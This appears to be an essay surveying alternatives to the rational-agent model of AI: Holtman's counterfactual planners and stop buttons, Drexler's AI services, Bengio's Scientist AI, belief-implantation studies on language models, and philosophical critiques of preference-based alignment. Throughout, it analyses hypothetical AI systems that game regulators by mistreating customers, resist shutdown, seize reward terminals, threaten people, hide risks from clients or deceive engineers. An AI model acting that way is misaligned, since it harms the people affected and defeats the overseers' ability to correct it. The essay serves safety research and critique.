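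Suppose that mistreating a customer saves the company $5 and that every complaint leads to a $100 fine. If a customer is 1% likely to complain, the expected fine is $1 and the company gains $4 on average. If a customer is 20% likely to complain, the expected fine is $20 and the company loses $15 on average. The AI will therefore mistreat any customer who is less than 5% likely to complain.

One of Holtman's solutions is to add pro-social terms to the reward function to penalize behaviour such as gaming the rules, breaking the law or deceiving people. For instance, he suggests multiplying any fine by 100. The AI would then count each fine as 10,000 and mistreat only people who are less than 0.05% likely to complain. That protects both customers in the example, but not someone who complains 0.01% of the time, perhaps because they have never heard of the regulator. Holtman recognizes this problem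 and thinks it would be safer to penalize mistreatment directly, using a measure that people have agreed on.

His other solution is to give the AI a deliberately incorrect world model. If the regulator isn't in the model, or the company leaves fines out of the profit calculation, the AI has no reason to consider who complains. The table shows the AI's expected gain from mistreating each kind of customer.

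| What the AI takes into account | Complains 0.01% of the time | Complains 1% of the time | Complains 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real fine | 4.99 | 4 | −15 |
| The fine multiplied by 100 | 4 | −95 | −1,995 |
| No fine | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No fine, but a penalty of 6 for mistreatment | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Deleting the fine from the AI's model ends the discrimination, but in this example it does so by making it profitable to mistreat everyone. Preventing the mistreatment therefore requires another rule, such as a filter that forbids it or a direct penalty. A penalty of 6 would protect all three customers even if the model included the fine, so deleting the fine would be unnecessary.

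The incorrect model is more useful if the other rule fails. Suppose there is no penalty, and the company has 500 customers who complain 1% of the time and 500 who complain 20% of the time. An AI that knows about the fine mistreats only the first 500, which produces about 5 complaints and a profit of 2,000. An AI that doesn't know mistreats all 1,000, which produces about 105 complaints and a loss of 5,500, because the company still pays the fines. The customers are worse off, but the regulator is much more likely to notice and the managers have a reason to step in.

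Holtman doesn't claim that all gaming is wrong. Some people might accept it if even the worst treatment stayed within normal business practice. He also expects some gaming to continue after fines are deleted, because the regulator may affect profits in other ways. For example, a public reprimand might reduce sales, and the AI could learn to avoid provoking one. He is more worried about a future in which every company and customer has such an AI and competition forces them all to game one another. In 2021, he thought this would require at least one more major technical breakthrough.

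### Planning in an altered world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes how to build machines that act on a deliberately incorrect model of the world, as people sometimes do. Children pretend that the floor is lava, and a business owner can treat men and women alike while knowing that one group is more profitable.

He uses causal models, which are diagrams where an arrow from one quantity to another means that the second depends on the first. Changing part of the diagram produces a model of a different world. Suppose a player throws a green die and a red die and adds up the numbers. Replacing the red die in the model with one that has a six on every side, and changing nothing else, raises the average score from 7 to 9.5.

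Holtman's agents have a *learning world*, where they act and collect observations, and a *planning world*, a model they build from those observations. The designer specifies how the planning world must differ from the real one. At each step, the agent works out which action would earn the most reward in the planning world, then performs that action in the real world.

One of these agents makes paperclips and has a terminal through which people can replace its reward function. The terminal lets people correct their mistakes, but the agent also has a reason to use it. Suppose the agent can either make 10 paperclips in the first step or spend that step entering a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000. The table shows the total reward it would expect over two steps, if it makes paperclips in the second step either way and later rewards count in full.

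| First step | Accurate planning world | Altered planning world |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Enter the new function | 0 + 10^10000 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

If its planning world were accurate, the agent would have reason to fight the people guarding the terminal for even a 1% chance of reaching it. Holtman removes this incentive by redirecting some of the arrows, so that all future rewards in the planning world depend on the current reward function, whatever anybody enters later. Entering a new function then only wastes a step. If people enter a correction, the agent builds its next planning world with the new function and starts to pursue that.

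Holtman's stop button works in a similar way. Pressing it stops the agent in the real world but has no effect in the planning world, so the agent gains nothing directly by preventing a press. Unlike the robot in Russell's off-switch game, Holtman's agent can be certain of its goal and still have no direct reason to resist.

The agent has no reason to protect the terminal or the button either. Holtman points out that it might dismantle the terminal for scrap metal, and suggests putting the terminal far away and supplying scrap closer to the factory. The agent could also have an indirect reason to block the button. If it considers threatening people into helping make paperclips, it may predict that the threats will work better if those people, who believe the button works, can't reach it. It might also build a second machine without a stop button, which Holtman says is still an unsolved problem.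 He concludes that no single mechanism can remove all the risk, so powerful agents need several.

As another safeguard, Holtman would stop the agent automatically if the total reward it expects to achieve exceeds a set limit. He follows the philosopher Bertrand Russell in treating this ability to achieve goals as power, not intelligence. It can come from good reasoning, plentiful resources or both. He judges the agent's learning separately, by how well its predictions match the world, without considering reward.

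Separating learning from reward maximization is probably Holtman's most important change to the definition. An agent that plans with a false model looks defective if intelligence is simply reward maximization, but under the separation it can learn about the world very well and still make decisions that earn less reward. Holtman accepts that his modified systems do worse by their reward functions alone, and thinks that society is better off with them.

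### Why neural networks are hard to edit

To redirect an arrow, a designer has to know where it is in the model, which is easy if somebody built the model by hand. But a neural network that has learned that the floor is made of wood stores that fact across a huge set of numbers. In 2021 Holtman described writing software that could reliably edit those numbers, so that the network represents the floor as lava instead, as an open research problem.

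He partly avoids the problem by leaving the network unchanged and building the causal diagram around it. In the paperclip example, the network could predict what happens in the factory while ordinary code selects the reward function. The company in the regulator example could leave fines out of its profit calculation without editing the network. But this doesn't work for something represented only inside the network, such as what it has learned about the regulator's habits.

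Some reinforcement learning systems don't predict future states, so they have no planning world to alter. In theory, a developer could train such a system to choose the same actions as a counterfactual planner, but Holtman warns that this might take an impractical amount of training. The stop button is much easier to add to these systems.

### Teaching models something false

Researchers have since learned more about how to make a network act on a falsehood. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compares three ways to try to make a large language model believe 24 false claims, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers stated the claim persuasively in the prompt, edited the network's weights directly, or trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true. They then tested whether the model used the claim in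 related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, whether it stuck to the claim when challenged, and whether the claim looked like a true statement in the model's internal activity.

Direct editing, the closest of the three to the software Holtman imagined, did badly on all the tests. Prompting worked for related tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim under pressure. Training on documents usually produced beliefs that the model kept in a debate with another model, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. For instance, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

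Holtman doesn't need a model to believe the false claim, just as children don't need to believe that the floor is lava to pretend that it is. For his purposes, whether the model reliably acts as if the claim were true matters more than whether it represents the claim as false. Prompting also fails to produce that reliable behavior.

Training a new model for each falsehood is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead trained one small model to accept any claim in a marked part of its prompt. They tested it on claims it hadn't seen in training and counted how often it acted on a claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. That is impressive, but a safeguard that fails about one time in seven is not good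 enough for a dangerous system. The model was also easier to talk out of its beliefs than models trained on a single claim.

However, it kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, while the models trained on a single claim lost that ability. Holtman's approach needs a model with one false belief and accurate beliefs about nearly everything else, so losing that ability could matter as much as how well the false belief holds up.

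It may be easier to leave knowledge out in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on data from which researchers had removed text about biology with potentially dangerous uses. It reports that removing the text didn't reduce the models' general abilities, and that the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training intended to restore the missing knowledge. But the method suits a fairly self-contained subject. It would be much harder to remove the idea that regulators fine companies, which comes up in much ordinary writing about business.

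Others have tried to automate the editing or avoid it. *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (2026) describes agents that learn by trial and error which of a network's numbers to change. The agents reduced bias and removed chosen information, reportedly without making the network less useful. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes correcting the reward signal only where outside evidence shows it is wrong. This is closer to leaving fines out of the profit calculation than to editing what the AI knows about regulators.

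Even a perfect edit can cause problems when a system uses the model to plan. *RENEW* (2026) explains that a system that plans with a learned model can exploit the model's errors, producing plans that look excellent in the model but fail in reality. The company's AI does something similar when it mistreats everyone because fines no longer exist in its model. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) deals with accidental errors by letting an agent switch between planning with its model and following a learned policy directly. This could backfire when the model is deliberately incorrect, because an agent that learns to work around its model's errors might also work around the one its designers added to keep people safe.

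## Calls to separate intelligence from agency

Holtman's altered planners are still agents that choose actions to maximize a reward. Other critics think researchers should stop using the agent as their model of intelligence. A translation program could use a vast knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to find the right word without having any preference about what happens in the world afterwards. If a system can be highly intelligent without such preferences, the dangers Omohundro described come from giving it goals to pursue in the world, and people could get much of the benefit of its intelligence without doing so. Eric Drexler argued this in 2019 and Yoshua Bengio in 2025, though they disagree about how tempting it will be to build agents.

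### General intelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a response to discussions among AI safety researchers, Drexler (2019) points out that the rational agent began as an idealized model of human decision makers. People who picture advanced AI as a rational agent are therefore picturing something like a human mind, while the AI in use mostly provides services such as translation, image recognition and internet search.

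Drexler also thinks that the word "intelligence" conflates the capacity to learn with the competence that results from learning. The two go together in people, but engineers routinely separate them. For example, they train a translation system, then release a version that no longer learns. General intelligence therefore doesn't have to be a property of any one system. Drexler locates it in the ability to develop new services. When someone needs a task done that no existing service performs, development services build and test a system for it. He calls this arrangement *comprehensive AI services*.

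AI research is also a collection of tasks, and people can automate them one at a time. By 2017, programs were searching for better network designs and training algorithms. If this continues, AI could improve itself very quickly without any single system rewriting its own code. Drexler is responding to people who expected superintelligence to come from a self-improving agent. He thinks such an agent would be harder to build and, if it arrived at all, would arrive in a world that already had superintelligent services.

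He uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to support his own argument. If almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, a highly intelligent system can have the goal of translating one page in two seconds. A translator that stopped to acquire resources or prevent itself from being switched off would do this job worse, so strong optimization for the job should remove such behaviour. The argument depends on firm limits to the system's time and resources. Omohundro's chess robot had no such limits, so more computers would always be useful to it.

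### How services might develop a cancer drug

Drexler discusses an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which people give a superintelligent system the task of curing cancer. The system might steal resources, cover the countryside with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give one system the whole task. Biomedical research is already divided into many jobs, with different people responsible for them. The table applies his design for engineering services to an invented drug project.

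| Stage | What the services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a project | Compare proposals by cost, technical merit and likely effect on patients | Funders choose one |
| Setting requirements | Turn "a pill that shrinks this tumour and lets people keep working" into measurable targets, and ask about anything unclear | Doctors and patients settle the trade-offs |
| Finding a molecule | Generate candidates, simulate them and score them against the targets | Researchers choose from the shortlist |
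| Building a missing tool | Develop and test a new program that predicts liver damage | Researchers approve its release |
| Testing on people | Draft a trial and point out possible objections | Regulators approve it and patients consent |
| Treatment | Watch for unexpected side effects | Doctors prescribe the drug, and regulators can withdraw it |

The fourth row gives an example of a service that develops other services. The program for predicting liver damage is a separate product with a fixed job, so the molecule search doesn't have to change itself to gain the new ability.

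None of these components has the task of curing cancer. The molecule search only compares molecules, so it can't propose a plan to kidnap someone. But the service that drafts the trial does make plans involving people, and its safety depends on somebody noticing a bad plan. Drexler suggests training systems on sources such as law, news, fiction and advice columns to predict what people would approve of. These systems could point reviewers to the parts of a plan that matter.

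He regards human oversight as part of a design service's job, since a service that doesn't find out what its clients want is a poor one. In medicine, the law also requires oversight. He accepts that oversight won't prevent every problem, because people sometimes want things that harm them. He compares these to foods that stimulate the appetite regardless of their effect on health.

### Would an agent do the job better?

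One objection is that agents will outperform tools because they don't have to wait for people. Suppose a programming job takes 200 actions of 30 seconds each, or 100 minutes in total. If a person spends a minute approving each action, the job takes 300 minutes, and a competitor that lets its system act alone will finish three times as fast. If the person instead spends four minutes on each of five major decisions, the job takes only 120 minutes.

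Drexler expects people to hand over tactical decisions to AI systems in areas such as missile defence and financial trading, where a fraction of a second can matter. In strategy, quality usually matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. People can also approve very fast responses in advance, as the United States does in its nuclear strategy. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority, since they would gain little by giving it up.

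The distinction between tactical steps and major decisions is harder to apply than he suggests. A command that deletes a company's records may look like a tactical step before someone runs it. Approving major decisions also protects people only if they read the options carefully, and a busy manager who has seen 100 good recommendations may not read the next one.

An adviser could also influence the decision through how it describes the options. Suppose a plan would be worth 100 to a client who followed it, and clients follow it 30% of the time if they hear about the risks and 90% if they don't. If the developers score the adviser on results, its expected score is 30 if it discloses the risks and 90 if it hides them. Drexler would score the plan by its value *if* the client follows it. That is 100 in both cases, so the adviser gains nothing by hiding the risks.

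This removes one reason to deceive people, but developers would still have to check that the adviser's estimates are accurate. Drexler also concedes that competition for customers can bring the problem back, because the most appealing advice may win even when it is harmful, much as false news stories can attract the most attention.

### When services add up to an agent

Even if every service has a limited task, together they might pursue a goal that none has alone. For example, a retailer might connect services for forecasting demand, writing advertisements and setting prices, then retrain them all on the sales figures every week. The retraining would reinforce whatever increases sales, so the combined system could learn to mislead customers even though nobody gave any service that aim.

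Drexler replies that a group of agents is not equivalent to one agent and doesn't have to maximize a single utility function. Engineers can also limit each component's knowledge, resources and communication with other components, and have competing systems check each other's work. He expects optimization to remove activities that don't contribute to a component's task, because they waste computing power. That wouldn't help the retailer's customers, because misleading them contributes to sales.

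In his report, Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study, and he warns that organizations using AI services may seek power and resources. Services could also help people build dangerous agents. So Drexler makes a good case that a society could have very capable AI without open-ended agents, but a much weaker case that such a society would be stable.

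### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, write that AI researchers have taken human cognition as their model and so have pursued intelligence and agency together. They think that an AI needs three properties to escape human control:

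- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it.
- *Affordances* are the actions available to the system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but completely paralysed, may be very intelligent but has none.
- *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another, such as winning at chess over losing.

The *Scientist AI* proposed by Bengio and his colleagues would be intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals. Its only action would be to give the probability of an answer. They think removing either the ability to act or the goals would be enough, but they restrict both because agency comes in degrees and they want a margin for error.

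This account of intelligence leaves out the achievement of goals. By contrast, a Scientist AI could score on Legg and Hutter's measure only in environments that reward correct answers. But in a late-2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio says that his view of intelligence "has been refined" rather than reversed, and that he now concentrates on how intelligence can serve bad goals. Like Russell, he mainly wants to change what researchers build.

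A Scientist AI has two parts. The *world model* proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. The *inference machine* uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is correct.

Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because a short theory can have consequences that are very hard to work out. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. Physicists can write down the laws that govern a molecule far more easily than they can predict its behaviour. Once the world model has good theories, it can generate simulated examples to train the inference machine, which should reduce the need for real data. Researchers had tried the proposed methods only on short theories in particular subjects, so it was unclear whether they would work at the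 scale of leading AI systems.

### Two theories about a chemical

The world model weighs a theory T, given data D, by

$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-L(T)} \times P(D \mid T)$$

L(T) is the length of the theory in bits, and P(D | T) is the probability of the data if the theory is true. The sign ∝ means that one scales the results so that the probabilities of all theories add up to 1. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, every extra bit halves the weight.

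Suppose a factory wants to release a new chemical into a river. One theory, which takes 20 bits to state, is that bacteria soon break the chemical down. Another, which takes 21 bits, is that the chemical slowly builds up in fish. Both theories explain the short laboratory tests equally well. The first is then twice as likely as the second because it is one bit shorter.

| | Probability of the theory | Probability of serious harm if it is true |
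|---|---|---|
| Bacteria break the chemical down | 67% | 1% |
| The chemical builds up in fish | 33% | 90% |

An AI that uses only the more probable theory will report a 1% risk. Averaging the two theories' estimates, weighted by probability, gives 0.67 × 1% + 0.33 × 90%, or about 30%. If the regulator's limit is 5%, the factory can release the chemical under the first estimate but not under the second.

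Ordinary training can easily produce the first answer, because a standard training objective doesn't reward a network for keeping two explanations that fit the data equally well. Averaging also makes the answer depend less on the language in which the AI states its theories. If another language made the second theory one bit shorter than the first, the answer from the likelier theory would jump from 1% to 90%, while the average would rise from 31% to 60%. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language is still an open question.

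More evidence can settle the matter. Suppose a year-long test finds no trace of the chemical in fish, a result with a probability of 95% if the first theory is true and 2% if the second is. The second theory's probability then falls to about 1%, and the average risk falls to 1.9%. The factory can go ahead, so in this case caution delays it by a year.

Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposes a stricter rule for catastrophic harms, under which an AI should reject an action if *any* plausible theory predicts major harm. If a theory with a 3% probability predicts that an action will certainly be disastrous, the average risk may still be under 5%, but the action fails this rule if 3% counts as plausible.

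Neither rule works if the world model never generates the right theory. An AI that hadn't considered build-up in fish would confidently report 1%. Bengio considers missing theories the most serious kind of error, since a false theory usually only makes the AI too cautious. He suggests making sure that the AI considers every theory in the scientific literature, so that it could miss only theories that people have also missed. That would be a useful minimum, but a superintelligent agent might find plans whose dangers no human theory covers.

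### Predictions that change what they predict

A system that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on its answers. Suppose depositors ask it how likely their bank is to fail. An answer of 2% would keep them calm, and an answer of 90% would make them rush to withdraw their money, so either answer would prove accurate. A system with a hidden preference could therefore choose the one that suited it.

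In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking an AI system what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world, for example because somebody deleted it immediately. This question has one correct answer. A second copy of the system could then judge whether showing people that answer would be harmful. The method works well if the prediction has little influence, but for the bank, it might give a figure that stops being accurate once the depositors read it.

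Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025. They let the predictor forecast the effects of publishing each possible answer. If several answers would prove correct once published, a separate program chooses between them by rules that people can inspect. For the bank, the rules would presumably favour 2%. This prevents the predictor from making the choice secretly, but it gives whoever writes the rules some power over events.

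A predictor might also learn to make the world more predictable, since that would improve its accuracy. To avoid encouraging this, Bengio and colleagues train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. Developers also can't choose between versions based on how well their predictions turned out in use. They can add later events to the data for a future version, but only as facts for it to explain. Companies normally improve their products by watching how customers respond, so many of them would find this rule costly to follow.

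### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with access to a good predictor can build an agent from it. A user could ask the predictor what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, take that action, describe the result and ask again. A short program could run this loop without the user. The whole system would pursue the user's goal even though the predictor had no goal of its own.

Bengio and his colleagues recognized this in 2025. They propose using a second Scientist AI as a guardrail, which estimates the probability that a question or answer will lead to harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. It could also check the actions of other developers' agents. But the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the system it checks, so the safest design may also be the most expensive. A user who controls the software can also remove the guardrail, so the 2025 paper says that this problem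 also needs laws and international treaties. The 2026 paper acknowledges that its guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor in an agent.

An online critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that the design would have the same alignment failures as agents, and that an AI is unlikely to be able to predict the world without being able to model itself. The second objection applies better to the 2025 paper, which proposed a system without awareness of its own situation. In the 2026 version, the predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers, and its safety depends on how it learned to give them.

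Even if the design works, companies may prefer agents. Bengio and his colleagues expect profit, military rivalry and competition between AI companies to create strong pressure to build them, and they cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars. Drexler holds nearly the opposite view, that open-ended agents offer little extra value. If he is right, people would lose little by avoiding such agents, whereas Bengio's view implies that governments will probably have to stop companies from building them.

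Bengio replies that people don't need agents for the benefits they care about most. A Scientist AI could propose the experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories, and researchers could carry them out. He and his colleagues also hope that countries would agree more readily to restrict agents if they had a safer way to get those benefits. This reply is fairly convincing for medical research, but less so for automating office work.

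### What LawZero has produced

Bengio announced LawZero on 3 June 2025. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that LawZero had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. The researchers planned to start from open-source models, demonstrate the method, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund a system as large as the leading ones.

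By January 2026, Bengio said he was convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals, though he had been desperate three years earlier, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). The organization's main published result since then is the mathematical safety argument of July 2026.

Bengio has told 80,000 Hours that a Scientist AI would learn from a modified form of the kind of data current models learn from. If a web page states that an herb cures colds, the modified data record only that somebody made this claim. During training, the system has to consider the truth of the claim as one possible explanation of why the person made it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this as a way to learn from human writing without absorbing people's goals and biases. The aim is to separate questions about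 the herb from questions about what people say about it.

Bengio and his colleagues then ask how likely it is that training will produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Their bound is

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \leq C \times R$$

They group randomly initialized predictors by performance on the training objective and find the share of dangerous ones in each group. R is the largest of these shares. C is the factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

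They expect R to be tiny because a guarded predictor would have to make many coordinated errors to carry out a difficult harmful plan. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and a flawed guardrail misses each dangerous step 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it misses all 20 is 1 in 10^20. But errors often have a common cause. A guardrail that doesn't recognize a certain kind of cyberattack might miss every step that involves one, so the chance of missing all 20 could be close to 10%. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. Both expectations are plausible, but the paper supports them with arguments and doesn't measure R or C in a trained system.

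The result also leaves out some important dangers. It covers harm from hidden goals in the predictor, but not mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. If the data contained no hint that a chemical builds up in fish, a predictor with no hidden goals could still approve the chemical's release. The paper also doesn't cover what happens when several such predictors interact.

The 2026 paper describes what data preparation must achieve but does not give a complete algorithm for it. LawZero's main achievement up to late 2026 is therefore a clearer account of what would make such a system safe. The paper's claims about accuracy and safety still need tests on a large working model. In the CBS News interview, Bengio also called on companies to stop developing ever more capable AI systems.

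### Drexler's picture and the spread of agents

AI companies have meanwhile continued to develop agents. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported in 2025 that OpenAI, Google and others were investing heavily in agents to create virtual employees that could do almost any job. In January 2026, according to Infobae, Bengio acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still pursuing autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs.

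This contradicts Drexler less than it seems to. He expected people to want systems that plan and act, and he counted agents with limited tasks among the services. A coding agent that fixes a fault and then stops is one such agent. Companies still train their models centrally, release a version and later replace it, much as he described. Language models have also confirmed that a program can use very broad knowledge for a task as limited as translating a letter.

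Drexler was less accurate about where general ability would come from. He expected many specialized systems to provide it by working together, and found it hard to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research as a single task for a generic system to learn. Today, one language model can translate, write software and suggest experiments, and companies turn it into an agent by giving it tools and training it to use them. This weakens one of his safeguards. In the invented drug project, the molecule search couldn't plan a kidnapping because it only handled molecules, but a general model doing the same job isn't limited to molecules.

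Training systems to act has probably also made them more capable. The best score on a test of real software engineering problems rose from 2% to 71.7% during 2024, which TIME links to training on checkable rewards. Some of the rise must come from improvements in the underlying models, but it still supports the objection that agents can outperform tools for reasons other than speed.

People still choose most of the tasks, as Drexler predicted. But his case for leaving tactical decisions to machines depends on the machines staying within the plan that people approved. TIME reports that an agent from the coding company Replit ignored an explicit instruction, but notes that nearly all known cases of AI systems misleading people or evading shutdown came from contrived experiments. If such failures become common in ordinary use, people will have to supervise many smaller decisions too, and the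 job that took 120 minutes will take closer to 300.

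## Calls to replace instrumental rationality

Drexler and Bengio treat intelligence and goals as separate, and want to build systems with a lot of intelligence and few goals. More radical critics reject this separation, and with it the idea that intelligence is instrumental rationality, or skill at choosing means to given ends. Some argue that a machine isn't properly intelligent if it can reach any end but can't tell a good one from a pointless one. Others argue that people can't simply give a highly intelligent machine its ends, because such a machine would develop its own.

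### Reasons for having an end

Russell wants machines to pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) argues that he should have gone further.

1. Under the standard model, a machine that takes efficient means to a pointless end counts as intelligent.
2. Under Russell's model, it still counts as intelligent if people want the pointless end.
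3. People sometimes want things that aren't good to do, as Russell himself accepts.
4. A machine that only works out what people want will therefore sometimes do what there is no good reason to do.
5. An intelligent machine must be able to judge ends as well as means.

Wright and Sparks, philosophers at California Polytechnic State University, say such a machine would respond to *normative reasons*, considerations that count for or against doing something. They don't claim it would have free will or be capable of virtue.

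They also think this explains why a machine should be uncertain about ends, unlike Russell's account, in which they consider the uncertainty ad hoc. Whether an end is worth pursuing is a hard question, so a machine that asks it ought to be uncertain. Suppose a company tells an AI to drain a marsh and build a car park. Russell's machine might ask whether the company really wants this, and once it is 99% sure, it has little left to ask. A machine that responds to reasons could be just as sure of what the company wants but only 60% sure that draining the marsh is a good idea. To find out more, it would have to ask people who understand flooding or live downstream.

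This kind of uncertainty is better for the marsh, but it doesn't solve the off-switch problem. The machine may become 99% sure that its goal is good, which would give it a reason to resist people who disagree. Russell's machine, by contrast, is at least trying to do what those people want.

### Four people who need help

The same two philosophers compare two kinds of assistant in *Human-Centered AI* (Sparks and Wright 2023). One is based on the assumption, common among economists, that people have stable, consistent preferences. The other is based on Aristotle's view that being rational includes having good ends.

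| Person | Economic assistant | Aristotelian assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ebenezer neglects everything else for money, and consistently prefers to | Checks that he isn't mistaken about what he wants, then helps him get richer | Takes his true end to be the right amount of money in a good life, and doesn't serve the obsession |
| Sherlock takes a drug although he judges that he should stop | Has to decide whether his words or his actions show his preference | Trusts his judgment and helps him quit |
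| Carnegie gives to charity but hates doing it | Sees little to correct | Helps him bring his feelings into line with his choice |
| Emma gives to one person in need and ignores the next | Helps her discover what she really prefers | Helps her learn what is worth wanting |

An economist could say that Sherlock wants the drug but also wants not to want it. Sparks and Wright reply that this model doesn't explain why the second preference should take priority, so the assistant could just as well remove the conflict by persuading him to accept his addiction.

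They also dispute Russell's history. Aristotle did write that people deliberate about means and not ends, but Sparks and Wright read this in light of his comparison with geometry. Someone who draws a square inside a circle must use legitimate constructions at every step, not just end up with the right shape. In the same way, an orator who deceives the audience hasn't found a means to good persuasion. On this reading, nobody can deliberate well in the service of a bad end, so Aristotle is a poor precedent for the standard model.

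One objection is paternalism, since Ebenezer hasn't asked anyone to correct his values. Sparks and Wright answer that a machine would have to learn about the human good from people, because only people feel the fear and compassion that human virtues involve. This gives people some control over what the machine learns, but Ebenezer still gets an assistant that overrules him. Sparks and Wright concede that a more limited standard may be enough, such as John Stuart Mill's view that people may make their own choices unless they harm others. Under that standard, the machine wouldn't help with harmful acts, but it also wouldn't need a complete theory of the good life.

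### Preferences with gaps

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize expected utility theory, the theory behind the economic assistant. They argue that it describes how an agent should satisfy its preferences but not where those preferences should come from. They also deny that a rational agent has to maximize expected utility.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly object to *completeness*, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which says that, given any two outcomes, a rational agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a secure country without political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, adding $1,000 to one option would make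 them prefer it, but it may not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap*.

The usual argument against such gaps is that other people can exploit them:

- The person starts with a place in the democratic country and $1,000.
- Somebody offers to swap this for a place in the secure country. The person doesn't prefer what they have, so they may accept.
- Somebody then offers a place in the democratic country without the $1,000. Again the person has no preference, so they may accept, and they end up $1,000 worse off than when they started.

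The philosopher Elliott Thornley and others have pointed out that an agent can defend itself simply by refusing any offer that is worse than something it has already turned down. The person gave up the democratic country with $1,000, so they refuse the same country without the money. They keep the gap in their preferences and lose nothing. This defence doesn't help Omohundro's traveller, who kept paying to go round in circles, but it means that an agent can avoid exploitation without a utility function.

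Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that for many utility functions, finding the best choice takes an impractical amount of computing. The theory also predicts very little unless one knows something about the utility function, since even a machine that does nothing maximizes a function that gives the highest value to doing nothing.

Gaps in an assistant's preferences might even make it safer. Suppose an assistant earns 0.9 points for summarizing an article and 0.5 for checking a proof. If it tries to maximize its total points, it has a reason to steer the user towards summaries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an assistant that has preferences about how well it does each task, but none between a day of summaries and a day of proofs. It would work hard on whatever the user chose and have no reason to influence the choice.

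### Norms for a role

An assistant with gaps in its preferences could still do something terrible very efficiently within a single task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore need a standard for its behaviour, and they don't think the user's preferences can provide it. A reward function works for a travel planner, because people can easily trade cost against comfort. But if an assistant helps someone for years, that person's preferences will change. They may change through learning, drift, choosing a new way of life, or getting used to bad conditions, and it isn't clear which version of the person the assistant should serve.

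"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should follow norms that suit their social roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that everyone concerned should negotiate these norms. A tutor and a travel planner, for example, would follow different norms. There would be many such systems instead of one powerful system that serves the combined preferences of humanity.

This proposal avoids settling what makes a human life good, which was the difficulty for the Aristotelian assistant. But a role can have bad norms, and the people who agree on those norms may leave out the people they harm, as two shops leave out their customers when they agree to keep prices high. The proposal protects people only if they or their representatives take part in the negotiation.

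### Promoting honesty honestly

In February 2026, Peli Grietzer proposed a different standard in *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient. He expects an advanced AI to find ways around a rule such as "never lie", but giving it honesty or transparency as a goal could be worse. An AI with the goal of maximizing its own transparency over its lifetime might deceive its engineers, or even seize power, to prevent anyone from ever making it less transparent.

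Grietzer argues that rational people take part in *practices*, such as mathematics, friendship and art, and don't really have final goals. Each practice has its own standards of good work. He sums up the attitude as "promote x x-ingly". For example, a mathematician promotes mathematics by doing good mathematics. Grietzer quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that the best mathematics tends to generate more good mathematics of many kinds. A fine theorem is therefore both good work in itself and a contribution to later work, and its value doesn't divide naturally into a means and an end.

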